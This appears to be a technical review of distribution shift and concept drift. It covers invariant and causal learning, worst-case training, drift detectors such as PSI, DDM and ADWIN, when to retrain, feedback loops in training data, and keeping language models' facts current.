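Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares relations to the label instead of distributions of features:

minimise Σ R_e(f∘φ), subject to f being the best possible classifier on top of φ in every period e

Suppose the changeable feature was right 95% of the time in one training period and 70% in another. A model using this feature alone should assign its predictions a probability of 95% in the first period and 70% in the second, so no single f is best in both, and the feature violates the constraint. The stable feature was right 75% of the time in each period, so it satisfies the constraint.

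A related method, V-REx, penalises unequal losses:

minimise Σ R_e(f∘φ) + β × variance of the R_e

This adds an assumption that all periods are equally hard. If one period simply has noisier labels, even a correct model has unequal losses.

Both methods need training periods in which the changeable feature's accuracy differs. If it was 90% accurate in every past period, nothing in the data distinguishes it from a stable feature. Both methods will keep it, and accuracy will still fall to 10% when its relationship to the outcome reverses. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) cites earlier work which found that IRM may learn non-causal features.

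Another approach is to choose the features that cause the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, give the theoretical argument as a formula:

θ_causal = the θ that minimises the largest expected loss over all Q

where Q ranges over every distribution that outside interventions on the inputs could produce. A predictor based on the label's direct causes has the best guarantee when the inputs may change arbitrarily but the process that produces the label stays the same. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) proves a related result, with conditions under which a predictor that ignores a spurious factor is also the best in the worst case.

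The guarantee requires the data to include all the direct causes. Reddy and colleagues simulated a case in which a hidden variable affects both X and Y, and its average differs between environments. Y rises with X within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope, and IRM and V-REx give similar results. The lack of a variable for English ability in Liu and colleagues' income data may have had a comparable effect.

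Causal relations can change as well. Nastl and Hardt cite research finding that smaller school classes improved results much more in Tennessee than in California. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) proposes a stress test for such changes. The test fits a causal model to existing data, strengthens or weakens one relation at a time, and generates new cases from the altered model. The "breaking point" is the smallest change, such as a 35% weakening, that pushes a classifier below a chosen standard. The test depends on a correct causal model, but it lets an operator check how a specific feared change would affect the classifier before deployment.

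### Minimising the worst loss

Worst-case training does not require any feature to be constant. The designer lists possible futures, 𝒬, and looks for the predictor with the smallest maximum loss:

minimise over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of R_Q(f_θ)

In Group DRO, a common version, 𝒬 consists of groups in the training data, such as past periods. If one period comes from before a reversal and another from after it, the changeable feature's worst accuracy is 10% and the stable feature's is 75%, so worst-case training selects the stable one.

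Worst-case training relies on 𝒬 containing something close to the real future. If the changeable feature never fell below 80% in the past, worst-case training produces a predictor that uses it and fails when it reverses. Making 𝒬 larger can make the predictor too conservative. If 𝒬 also includes a future in which the stable feature reverses, the safest predictor ignores both features and guesses at random.

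### Tests under natural shifts

Nastl and Hardt compared models that use only causal features with models that use every available feature on 16 tasks with tabular data, including income, diabetes, voting and hospital mortality. They used published research to pick features that almost certainly cause the label, and a larger set of "arguably causal" ones. They trained the models on some places or groups of people and tested them on both those groups and new ones. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature were at least as accurate in both tests, up to statistical error.

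The causal features held little information, which partly explains this result. Only four of the 23 features for income were causal, and only five of the 7,491 for hospital mortality. In seven tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the most common label. They weren't more robust either, and their accuracy often fell further between familiar and new groups than that of models with all features. The one clear exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model lost less accuracy because it always predicted the same outcome.

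Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM, V-REx and three related methods on the eight tasks where they could run them, and none beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any task. Adding features that the label causes, such as high blood pressure when predicting diabetes, improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks that had such features.

Reddy and colleagues ran several training methods on the same kind of data with the same three feature sets. The table shows average accuracy on new groups.

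| Training method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

With all features, IRM's accuracy fell 6.3 points between familiar and new groups, while XGBoost's fell 8.2. IRM was still 12 points less accurate than XGBoost on the new groups. That gap probably overstates IRM's weakness, because the figures average over five random settings for each method, and careful tuning could help IRM more than XGBoost.

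Reddy and colleagues blame hidden variables that affect both inputs and labels. In the food stamp data, for example, each state's economic policies may influence both household income and who receives food stamps. If such variables change, there may be no fixed relation between the recorded inputs and the label, and a predictor does better by learning a separate relation for each environment. Extra features help because some are proxies for the hidden variables, even if they don't cause the label.

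### The case for invariance

Defenders of causal methods object to the tests' choice of features and shifts. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three of the tasks with the largest gaps. For many features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, the relation to the label varied strongly between places, while many of the non-causal features were stable. A model using all features would be expected to win under those conditions, so the tests provide little evidence about predictors that really are invariant.

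The objection is sound, but it also means the method is hard to apply. If researchers who consult the medical and economic literature still pick features with unstable relations, an ordinary operator is unlikely to do better. Automatic methods did no better in Nastl and Hardt's tests. They rarely identified any causes, and one listed the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment.

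Machlanski and colleagues also give a simulated example in which the causal predictor wins. The label depends on one causal feature x and several others r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

The model with all features is better when s = 1 in both training and testing, but the model with x alone is better when s changes to −1. As in the break-even example, the non-causal features have to change a lot before dropping them helps.

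Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most standard tests contain no change that makes previously useful features harmful. On these tests, models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too, which would not happen if they relied on features that became harmful. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, finds that averages can conceal coherent subsets of the same datasets where higher accuracy on familiar data no longer goes with higher accuracy on new data.

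Tests that do include harmful changes give mixed results. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) predicted gene activity after experimenters altered other genes. When the altered gene was strongly correlated with the target but did not affect it, predictors based on an invariant subset made less severe mistakes than those trained on all the pooled data. Ignoring all the genes and predicting the average also worked fairly well in these cases, so most of the benefit may have come from avoiding the altered gene. In *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a simulated study of lung cancer, a model with all features did slightly better on data similar to its training data, but a model limited to smoking and diet did better on a randomised trial.

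*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) planted misleading correlations in medical data and reversed them in the test data. Methods designed for such changes clearly beat ordinary training only when the planted correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than an ordinary model trained on data without the planted correlation.

A milder use of causal knowledge may work better. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal structure as a loose guide when constructing new features. Its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their original performance when the census data shifted from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a competing method that built features from correlations alone did worse than using the raw inputs.

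For most natural shifts measured so far, using all the features works better. Dropping one makes sense when operators have a specific reason to expect its relation to the label to reverse and new labels will arrive too late to correct the model. Most of this evidence compares places or groups, though, and the changes may differ for a model that stays in one place.

### Does an invariant model relearn more slowly?

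An invariant model could slow adaptation by starting from lower accuracy, because it ignores useful features, or by needing more new examples to learn a changed relation. The studies above support the first possibility but do not test the second, because they freeze each model before the test.

An invariant model can adapt faster or slower than an ordinary one, depending on how much the changeable feature's effect shifts. Suppose a linear model's weight on that feature is +1 before a reversal and should be −1 afterwards. An ordinary model has to move the weight by 2, while an invariant model that kept the feature but gave it a weight of 0 has to move it by only 1. If each step closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, the invariant model gets within 0.1 of the target in about 23% fewer steps. After a small change, say from +1 to +0.8, the ordinary model adapts faster because it starts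 much closer to the target.

If φ has removed the feature altogether, as with the water level in the tank example, updating f cannot restore it. The operator must retrain φ, which usually takes more data. If the training penalty is left on, it can also keep the network from relearning the feature.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* cites the closest evidence, from studies in which researchers retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network on new labelled data. This update beat methods designed to learn robust features, which suggests that ordinary networks already contain the features they need after a change and mainly have to reweight them. But the studies compared accuracy after the update, so they don't show how many labels an invariant network would have needed to catch up.

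Few experiments seem to have tested directly whether invariance slows relearning. A clear test would train an invariant network and an ordinary one on the same labelled stream after a reversal, and count the examples each needs to reach the same accuracy. For now, slower relearning is plausible for networks that delete features but unproven in general.

### Keeping the stable part and relearning the rest

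A predictor can also separate stable features from changeable ones and update only the part of the model that uses the changeable ones. *Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister, 2024) does this for linear models whose coefficients change over time. The method uses a long history to find combinations of inputs whose relation to the label has stayed constant, estimates that relation once, and fits the rest of the model on recent data.

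With p coefficients and m recent observations, the error of a model fitted only to the recent data is at best of the order p/m. If n older observations determine the constant part, the error is of the order

(constant dimensions)/n + (changing dimensions)/m

One of their simulations has 10 dimensions, 7 of them constant, with 6,000 old observations and 30 recent ones. Ignoring the noise level, the error is 10/30 = 0.33 using the recent data alone and 7/6,000 + 3/30 = 0.10 using the split model. A model without the split would need about 99 recent observations to do as well. In this setting, separating out stable relations speeds adaptation because fewer parameters have to be estimated from the new data.

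Before any new labels arrive, the constant part can be used alone to predict. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that this is the best choice in the worst case if the rest can change arbitrarily. In the simulation, the constant part explained less of the historical data than an ordinary regression or a worst-case model based on past periods, but more of the data after the shift than either. The method assumes that the constant part stays constant, so if that part starts to drift, the method keeps using the old estimate and updates only the other coefficients.

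*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* goes further and relearns the changeable features without labels. In the break-even example, the two features agree on 70% of cases before the reversal and on 30% afterwards, if their errors are independent. The stable feature is right 75% of the time, so the changeable feature's accuracy is

(agreement − 25%) / 50%

An agreement of 30% therefore means the changeable feature is only 10% accurate, so the predictor should reverse it. Label delay no longer matters, so the feature may still be usable even if it reverses often.

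The full method, Stable Feature Boosting, trains the changeable part on the stable part's predictions and corrects for their known error rate. In the simulation with these numbers, ordinary training scored 9.9% after the reversal, IRM 74.9% and Stable Feature Boosting 89.2%. On Colored MNIST, relearning the colour raised the method's accuracy from 70.6% to 88.1%.

The gains were smaller on more realistic images. When trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches, the method reached 71.8% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for ordinary training, but its stable part alone reached 69.7%. On medical images of tissue from different hospitals, all methods performed about equally well after tuning. The method also needs a stable feature to start from, and the tests above show that these are hard to find.

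### Planning for plausible futures in suicide prediction

Xiong and colleagues try to make worst-case training less cautious by limiting the futures it considers. Their method, ADAPT, estimates a patient's risk of attempting suicide within a year, and has three steps:

1. Fit a separate model to each past year and to half of the current year's data.
2. Form weighted mixtures of these models, and keep those whose loss on the other half of the current data is at most a threshold τ. The remaining mixtures form the set of plausible futures, C(τ).
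3. Find the model β with the best worst-case result over that set:

minimise over β: max over futures in C(τ) of [loss of β − loss of the current year's model]

With an approximation, ADAPT chooses the model in C(τ) that is closest to the current year's model. Xiong and colleagues set τ halfway between the held-out loss of the current year's model and that of the best mixture of past models. If the current model fits at least as well as that mixture, it belongs to C(τ) and ADAPT returns it unchanged. Otherwise, ADAPT moves it towards the past models until its loss is low enough. Although ADAPT is described as a worst-case method, much of its benefit should therefore come from using history when current data are scarce. Consistent with this, ADAPT approached the current-year model in their simulations as the amount of current data grew.

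The main test used records of 412,943 mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. The table gives the average AUROC of models tested on patients from their training year, and of models trained on earlier years and tested on patients from 2020. The two columns cover different patients, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Method | Same year | Older models on 2020 patients |
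|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 |
| All years pooled | 0.800 | 0.846 |
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 |
| Worst case over all mixtures | 0.730 | 0.808 |

ADAPT was the most accurate method in both tests, so it gained robustness without giving up current accuracy. The method that guarded against every mixture did worst in both, which supports excluding implausible futures. When the team applied the Boston models to 2020 patients at Duke University's hospitals, ADAPT averaged 0.800 and the pooled model averaged 0.771.

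After two years, ADAPT had lost 2.6% and the pooled model 5.1%, as measured by the "aging effect" described earlier. After eight years, ADAPT had lost 7.7% and the pooled model 12.1%. ADAPT can therefore postpone retraining, but a new model still performed better.

The theory assumes that future patients have the same distribution of inputs as current ones, and that future relations between inputs and outcomes resemble mixtures of past and present ones. Hospitals broke the first assumption when they adopted new diagnostic codes around 2015, but ADAPT's score on 2020 patients was nearly the same for models from 2015 (0.863) and 2016 (0.869). The second assumption is harder to relax. In the break-even example, if the changeable feature's relation to the outcome has never reversed before, no mixture of past models contains the reversal, so ADAPT doesn't protect against it.

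## Watching for drift and deciding when to retrain

Even a method like ADAPT only postpones retraining, so operators need a way to tell when a model is out of date. They can watch the model's inputs, its predictions and, once true labels arrive, its errors.

### Monitoring inputs

The population stability index (PSI), which is popular in credit scoring, compares recent inputs with the training data one feature at a time:

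1. Divide the feature's training values into bins, usually ten with equal numbers of cases.
2. For each bin i, find the share of training cases, e_i, and the share of recent cases, a_i.
3. Calculate PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i).
4. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold, often 0.2.

In the earlier lending example, the share of self-employed applicants rose from 10% to 50%. With one bin for each type of applicant, the PSI is 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.1) − 0.4 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.88, which raises an alarm. A rise to only 20% gives a PSI of 0.08 and no alarm, although the model's error rises from 6.5% to 8%. The PSI is also the same in both directions, so a fall from 50% back to 10% would raise an alarm even though it would nearly halve the error.

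Small batches cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no drift. With 50 cases a day, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 cases a day, it raised alarms on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it raised none. Chance explains the result for 50 cases. With ten bins, the PSI of an unchanged feature averages about 9/50 = 0.18, so at least one of 14 independent features will pass the alarm threshold of 0.2 almost every day. With 100 cases a day, the same reasoning predicts alarms on only about a fifth of days, but Singh counted them on 29 out of 30, so something else, such as rare categories, probably added noise.

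Testing many features also raises the risk of a false alarm. If 14 independent tests run each day, each with a 5% false alarm rate, at least one will go off on 51% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but makes small shifts harder to detect. Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the results tables show identical counts with and without it, so the study is poor evidence of the correction's effect.

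A test that uses only the inputs cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In *What Changed?* (2026), an input-only detector called D3 raised no false alarms but missed every change of concept. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets with artificial changes inserted. The table gives the average rank of four of these detectors after sudden changes, from 1 (best) to 14 (worst).

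| Detector | Monitors | Features reordered | High values of a feature removed | One class made rarer | One class relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1.0 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 7.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| DDM | Errors | 11.4 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 9.9 |

ABCD(X) could not have detected the relabelling, because the inputs stayed the same. But removing a feature's high values changes the inputs, and making one class rarer usually does too, so ABCD(X)'s low ranks on those two changes reflect its own poor sensitivity rather than a limit shared by all input monitors.

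### Monitoring predictions and errors

A monitor of the model's outputs is not triggered by input changes that leave the predictions unchanged. In the screening example, it would detect the fall in the share of positive results from 22% to 6.7%. But a frozen model gives the same output for the same input, so this monitor also misses pure concept drift. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) found that input changes were often unrelated to changes in accuracy. Its method, MD3, tracks how many cases the classifier is uncertain about and needs labels only to confirm a suspected drift. Accuracy stayed close to that of a system with a label for every case.

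Error monitoring measures the harm directly, but only after labels arrive, and it doesn't show the cause. The error can rise for reasons that retraining won't fix, as with the lender's self-employed applicants.

### An error-rate alarm: DDM

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues proposed in 2004, treats a model's mistakes like defects on a production line:

1. After t labelled examples, calculate the error rate p and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/t).
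2. Store the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and start saving new examples.
4. If p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min, raise an alarm, replace the model with one trained on the saved examples, and restart the count.

*Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) traces the alarm level to the three-sigma rule, a convention in quality control.

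Suppose a model has made 5% errors over 1,000 examples. The standard error is 0.69 percentage points, so the alarm level is 5% + 3 × 0.69% = 7.07%. The error rate on new examples then jumps to 15%. After k more examples, the overall error rate is

p = (50 + 0.15k) / (1,000 + k)

If errors arrive exactly at these average rates, DDM issues a warning after about 72 new examples and an alarm after about 156. At the alarm, p has risen to only 6.35%, and s makes up the rest of the p + s threshold.

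After 10,000 quiet examples, the alarm level is lower, at 5.65%, but the alarm takes about 450 examples to trigger because the new errors have to shift an average that includes 10,000 old results. For a large jump, the delay grows roughly with the square root of the length of the quiet period.

A long history can help DDM detect small changes sooner. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7%, DDM needs about 2,900 new examples to raise an alarm after a quiet period of 10,000 examples, but about 12,000 after a quiet period of 1,000. With the shorter history, the alarm level of 7.07% is above the new error rate, so p + s only just reaches it.

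### An adaptive window: ADWIN

ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà proposed in 2007, compares recent errors with older ones instead of adding them to a single average:

1. Add each new result to a window, as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction.
2. Split the window at many different points into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁.
3. At each split, compare the difference between the two error rates with a threshold ε.
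4. If the difference exceeds ε at any split, drop the oldest results and check again. Otherwise, let the window grow.

A common form of the threshold is

ε = √(2σ²L/m) + 2L/(3m), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where σ² is the variance of the results in the window. L equals ln(2 ln(n)/δ), where n is the window's length and δ controls how readily the method accepts false alarms. The table gives the number of new examples each method needs to detect the jump from 5% to 15%, with δ at its usual setting of 0.002.

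| Quiet examples before the jump | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 156 | 284 |
| 10,000 | 450 | 196 |

ADWIN detects drift faster as the history grows, because a longer history gives a more precise estimate of the old error rate without diluting the new one. This avoids DDM's main weakness, but ADWIN is slower here when the history is short.

Both methods can miss a change that affects only some cases. Suppose that after 10,000 examples with a steady 5% error rate, the rate rises to 35% on a tenth of the stream. The overall rate rises to 8%, and ADWIN needs about 1,650 new examples to detect the change. A separate ADWIN for that tenth would need about 44 of its examples, or about 440 from the whole stream. Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, tested this idea by grouping similar inputs and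 running an ADWIN for each group. This approach cut retraining effort by up to 75% with competitive accuracy, although constant retraining on a sliding window was often more accurate. The changes in these tests were artificial and followed the groups, which favours local monitors. Running more monitors also raises the chance of a false alarm.

### False alarms and late alarms

In the DDM example with 1,000 examples before the change, an alarm set at two standard errors would come 72 examples after the change. At three standard errors it would come after 156, and at four after 256. Because the error rate is ten percentage points higher after the change, the 84-example delay from moving from two to three standard errors causes about eight extra errors per real change. That is worthwhile if the higher threshold prevents enough false alarms and needless retraining.

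*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compares ten drift detectors, run with their default settings on 16 data streams. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but it raised more false alarms than DDM, which responded more slowly. A separate test on one artificial stream with gradual drift shows how much such results depend on the model whose errors the detector monitors.

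| Model | Detector | Examples between false alarms | Average delay | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

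A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree that grows as data arrive, and the adaptive version also replaces branches that have become inaccurate. DDM raised very few false alarms with naive Bayes but one every 1,408 examples with the Hoeffding tree. With the adaptive tree, DDM was faster than ADWIN on the changes it caught, but it missed 80% of all changes. The average delay means little without the share of missed changes, because a detector that catches only the most obvious changes can have a short average delay.

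### Setting thresholds by later accuracy

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that drift detection should aim for accurate predictions rather than the best balance between false and late alarms. They prove that even a perfect detector may not give the best accuracy, for example if it reports a tiny change and triggers an update that discards useful knowledge.

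Their method, Dynamic Threshold Determination (DTD), can be added to existing detectors. When the detector's statistic passes the threshold, DTD runs three versions of the model on the next few batches of data:

- If a version updated one batch earlier does best, the alarm was late, and DTD lowers the threshold.
- If a version updated at the time of the alarm does best, the threshold stays the same.
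- If the version without an update does best, the alarm was probably false, and DTD raises the threshold slightly above the value that set it off.

On airline delay data, the detector HDDM-W raised 36 alarms, and the model it controlled was 48.64% accurate, worse than a coin toss. DTD reduced the alarms to three and raised accuracy to 58.31%. The gain was unusually large. With the same classifier and data, DTD raised accuracy with the detector DDM only from 52.94% to 53.60%. When the model trained only after alarms, DTD lowered accuracy with a related detector, HDDM-A, from 55.62% to 52.17%.

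Lu and colleagues also prove that the best changing threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one. This is true almost by definition, because a fixed threshold is a changing threshold that stays constant. The theorem doesn't show that DTD will find a better threshold, and DTD sometimes performs worse than fixed settings.

Higher accuracy after alarms is also weak evidence that the alarms were correct. If the data drift steadily, a "detector" that goes off every 500 examples detects nothing, but it keeps the model accurate by triggering regular updates. A good detector can also look bad if the model learns slowly after each alarm. As Cerqueira and colleagues note, such tests don't separate the quality of the detector from the adaptability of the model. They instead shuffle real data, insert a change at a known point and count an alarm as correct only if it comes within a set time afterwards.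 But shuffling removes seasons and other patterns in time, so a detector that does well in this test may still raise an alarm at a normal seasonal change. An operator can find out whether alarms improve accuracy by comparing them with a fixed schedule that allows the same number of updates.

### The cost of retraining

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats each new batch of data as a choice between keeping the model, which leads to extra errors, and retraining it, which uses money and computing time. The paper adds up the errors and the resources used for retraining over all batches, so both have to be measured in the same unit.

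Suppose a lender handles N applications a day, and each mistake costs c. Without retraining, the model's error rate rises by a every day. Retraining costs K and resets the rise to zero. If the lender retrains every T days, the average daily cost is

K/T + N × c × a × T/2

and the cheapest interval is

T = √(2K / (N × c × a))

If a model handles 1,000 applications a day, each mistake costs $50, the error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points a day, and retraining costs $10,000, the best interval between retrainings is 63 days. The table compares this interval with other schedules.

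| Retraining interval | Retraining cost per day | Error cost per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $1,429 | $18 | $1,446 |
| 30 days | $333 | $75 | $408 |
| 63 days | $159 | $158 | $316 |
| 365 days | $27 | $913 | $940 |

The best interval between retrainings doubles only when the cost of retraining quadruples. If labels arrive 90 days late, even a new model starts with 90 days' worth of extra error. This adds $450 a day to the cost of every schedule, so the best interval stays at 63 days.

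The formula assumes steady drift. If the error rate jumps at unpredictable times, an alarm can save money by triggering an update soon after each jump and avoiding updates in between. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) proposes forecasting how accurate current and future models will be, and using those forecasts to choose when to retrain.

### Schedules, alarms and budgets in practice

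Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared retraining policies on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 and tested each policy on every year from 2010 to 2018. Retraining cost 5 units, and recalibration, which corrects the predicted probabilities without changing the applicants' ranking, cost 1.

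| Policy | Average AUROC | Reported total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 45 |
| Act on alarms | 0.641 | 12 |

The alarm policy achieved 62% of the gain from yearly retraining with only one retraining and two recalibrations. These actions would cost 7 units at the stated prices, not the reported 12, but either figure is far below the 45 for yearly retraining. However, the policy's thresholds came from the same nine years as the test, so a real lender could not have known them in advance. The comparison also lacks a schedule of similar cost, such as retraining every four years, so we can't tell whether the alarm chose a good moment or any single retraining would have done as well. Yearly retraining had an unrealistic advantage too, because the model for 2015 learned from the outcomes of loans issued up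 to the end of 2014, and many of those outcomes would not yet have been known.

*RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) strictly limits model updates to an average of 10% of 250 time steps. Its rule keeps a running total that rises by 0.9 with each update and falls by 0.1 with each step without one, so it takes nine steps without an update to offset one update. The rule updates the model when the model's loss has risen far enough above its past best to outweigh this total. The tests used image collections in which new styles replaced old ones in different patterns. This table compares the rule's accuracy with that of evenly spaced updates.

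| Pattern of change | PACS: RCCDA | PACS: schedule | Digits-DG: RCCDA | Digits-DG: schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden bursts | 72.8% | 65.1% | 77.6% | 69.8% |
| Random spikes | 73.0% | 55.3% | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| One slow change and return | 72.0% | 65.5% | 74.6% | 72.7% |
| Repeated slow waves | 67.0% | 61.0% | 65.0% | 63.5% |

The rule helped most when changes were abrupt. Under slow change, it gained less than two points on Digits-DG, a collection of digit images, but about six on PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Results varied by several points between runs, so the small gains are uncertain. A simpler alarm updated the model when its loss rose well above recent levels. This alarm nearly matched RCCDA on one slow change in PACS (71.7%) but fell to 54.5% when the data changed in slow waves, where the loss rarely rises fast enough to trigger it.

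Retraining is only one response to an alarm. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) rate the burden of several: 12 units for retraining, 1.5 for going back to an earlier version of the model, 0.3 for passing cases to a person, 0.2 for recalibration and 0.05 for each new label. Their controller requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and uses them to calculate an upper limit on the current error rate. If that limit exceeds 20%, the controller stops relying on the model's predictions and schedules either a return to an earlier version or retraining.

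The number of labels matters a lot here. By a standard bound, 100 random labels put the upper limit about 12 points above the observed error rate, so the model passes only if it got fewer than 8% of them wrong. These labels cost 5 units, less than half the price of retraining. With 400 labels the margin shrinks to 6 points, but the labels cost 20 units, more than retraining itself. (The controller's own bound is stricter because it has to hold at every step.)

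On a stream of tissue images from different hospitals, scheduled retraining cost 41.5 units and had nine safety violations. The controller cost 24.6 units, had no violations, and recovered from changes in 62 steps rather than 96. Without the check on the error rate, the controller cost 18.7 units but had seven violations, so the check accounts for much of the improvement in safety. The result depends on the assigned costs, and the controller would lose some or all of its cost advantage if passing a case to a doctor cost much more than 0.3 units.

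### Full retraining, fine-tuning and forgetting

An operator can retrain a model from scratch or fine-tune it, which means continuing to train the existing model on new data. Fine-tuning usually takes less compute and keeps useful features, but it can overwrite what the model learned about cases missing from the new data. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. It does the most harm when old cases return. For instance, a model fine-tuned only on winter traffic may do badly the next summer.

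One remedy is to store some old examples and mix them into later training. But after concept drift, the stored labels may be wrong. Suppose the reader of property news has reversed her view of holiday homes, and half of each training batch consists of stored examples. Articles on holiday homes are then labelled relevant as often as irrelevant, so the filter can't learn her new preference.

In *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026) deal with this by replacing only the outdated part of the memory. When a test detects that a class has changed, their method deletes the stored examples of that class and adds a few new ones. Examples of other classes stay, so the network keeps training on them. On four image collections, they report that this matched full retraining with far fewer labels and much less computation.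 The changes altered how the images in a class looked but not what the class meant, so the results may not extend to reversed labels.

Keeping old versions of the whole model also protects against forgetting. In the controller experiment, the stream of hospital images returned to an earlier hospital, and going back to a saved model in that case takes an eighth of the resources that retraining does.

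### How retraining can make a model worse

A replacement model may have too few new examples to train on. In the DDM example, only about 84 arrive between the warning and the alarm. A model trained on those alone may well be worse than the old one, even though the old one is now wrong 15% of the time. Testing the new model on another 84 examples would not reliably show which is better, because a 15% error rate measured on so few cases has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Until more labels arrive, it's safer to run both models and switch only when the new one is clearly better.

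The model's decisions can also distort its training data. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 1,000 self-employed people apply, and 20% of them would default. Loan officers interview them and approve the 400 who seem safest, of whom 5% default. Of the other 600, 30% would have defaulted, but the lender never finds out. If the model's inputs leave out what the officers learned in the interviews, a model retrained on these loans will estimate a 5% risk for self-employed applicants in general. Rahman and Tabassum's data include only granted loans, so they have the same limitation.

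In medicine, a correct warning can look wrong because doctors act on it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors prevent 30 of those cases. The records then show only ten deteriorations. A model retrained on them will learn that such patients have a 10% risk, and may stop flagging the people its warnings had protected. An error monitor would report 90 false alarms, including the 30 prevented cases. More frequent retraining spreads the error faster. To avoid it, the hospital has to record treatments and take them into account. A lender doesn't see whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, but it can approve a small random sample of them and accept some extra defaults.

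Attackers can exploit retraining by supplying false data, which is known as *data poisoning*. Suppose a spam filter decides whether a phrase indicates spam by a majority of the last 100 user reports about it. A spammer with 51 fake accounts can reverse the filter's decision. If the filter uses the last 1,000 reports, the spammer needs 501. Using fewer reports lets the filter adapt faster to real changes but makes it easier to manipulate. A drift alarm can help the attacker if a burst of false reports triggers retraining on those reports.

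Operators can limit how much any one account contributes to the training data and test each new model on examples from a trusted source before using it. The trusted examples need regular updates, because after real concept drift, a test on outdated examples will reject a model that has correctly learned the new relation.

### Keeping language models up to date

Concept drift affects large language models when facts change, because the same question then needs a different answer. An operator can train the model further on new text, edit specific facts in its weights, or use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the question. With RAG, a new fact is available as soon as someone adds it to the collection, without any change to the model's weights.

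*RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) compared these approaches on facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025, such as company leaders and sports transfers. It assumed that the models had learned only from text from before this period. Some questions concerned one date, and others a series of changes or several linked events. The test also included questions about older history and common misconceptions, to check whether updates damaged existing knowledge.

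Plain retrieval and several of the training methods struggled. Liu and colleagues identify forgetting and confusion about the order of events as major problems. Training can replace an old fact that is still the right answer to a question about the past, while retrieval keeps both the old and new facts but may select the wrong one.

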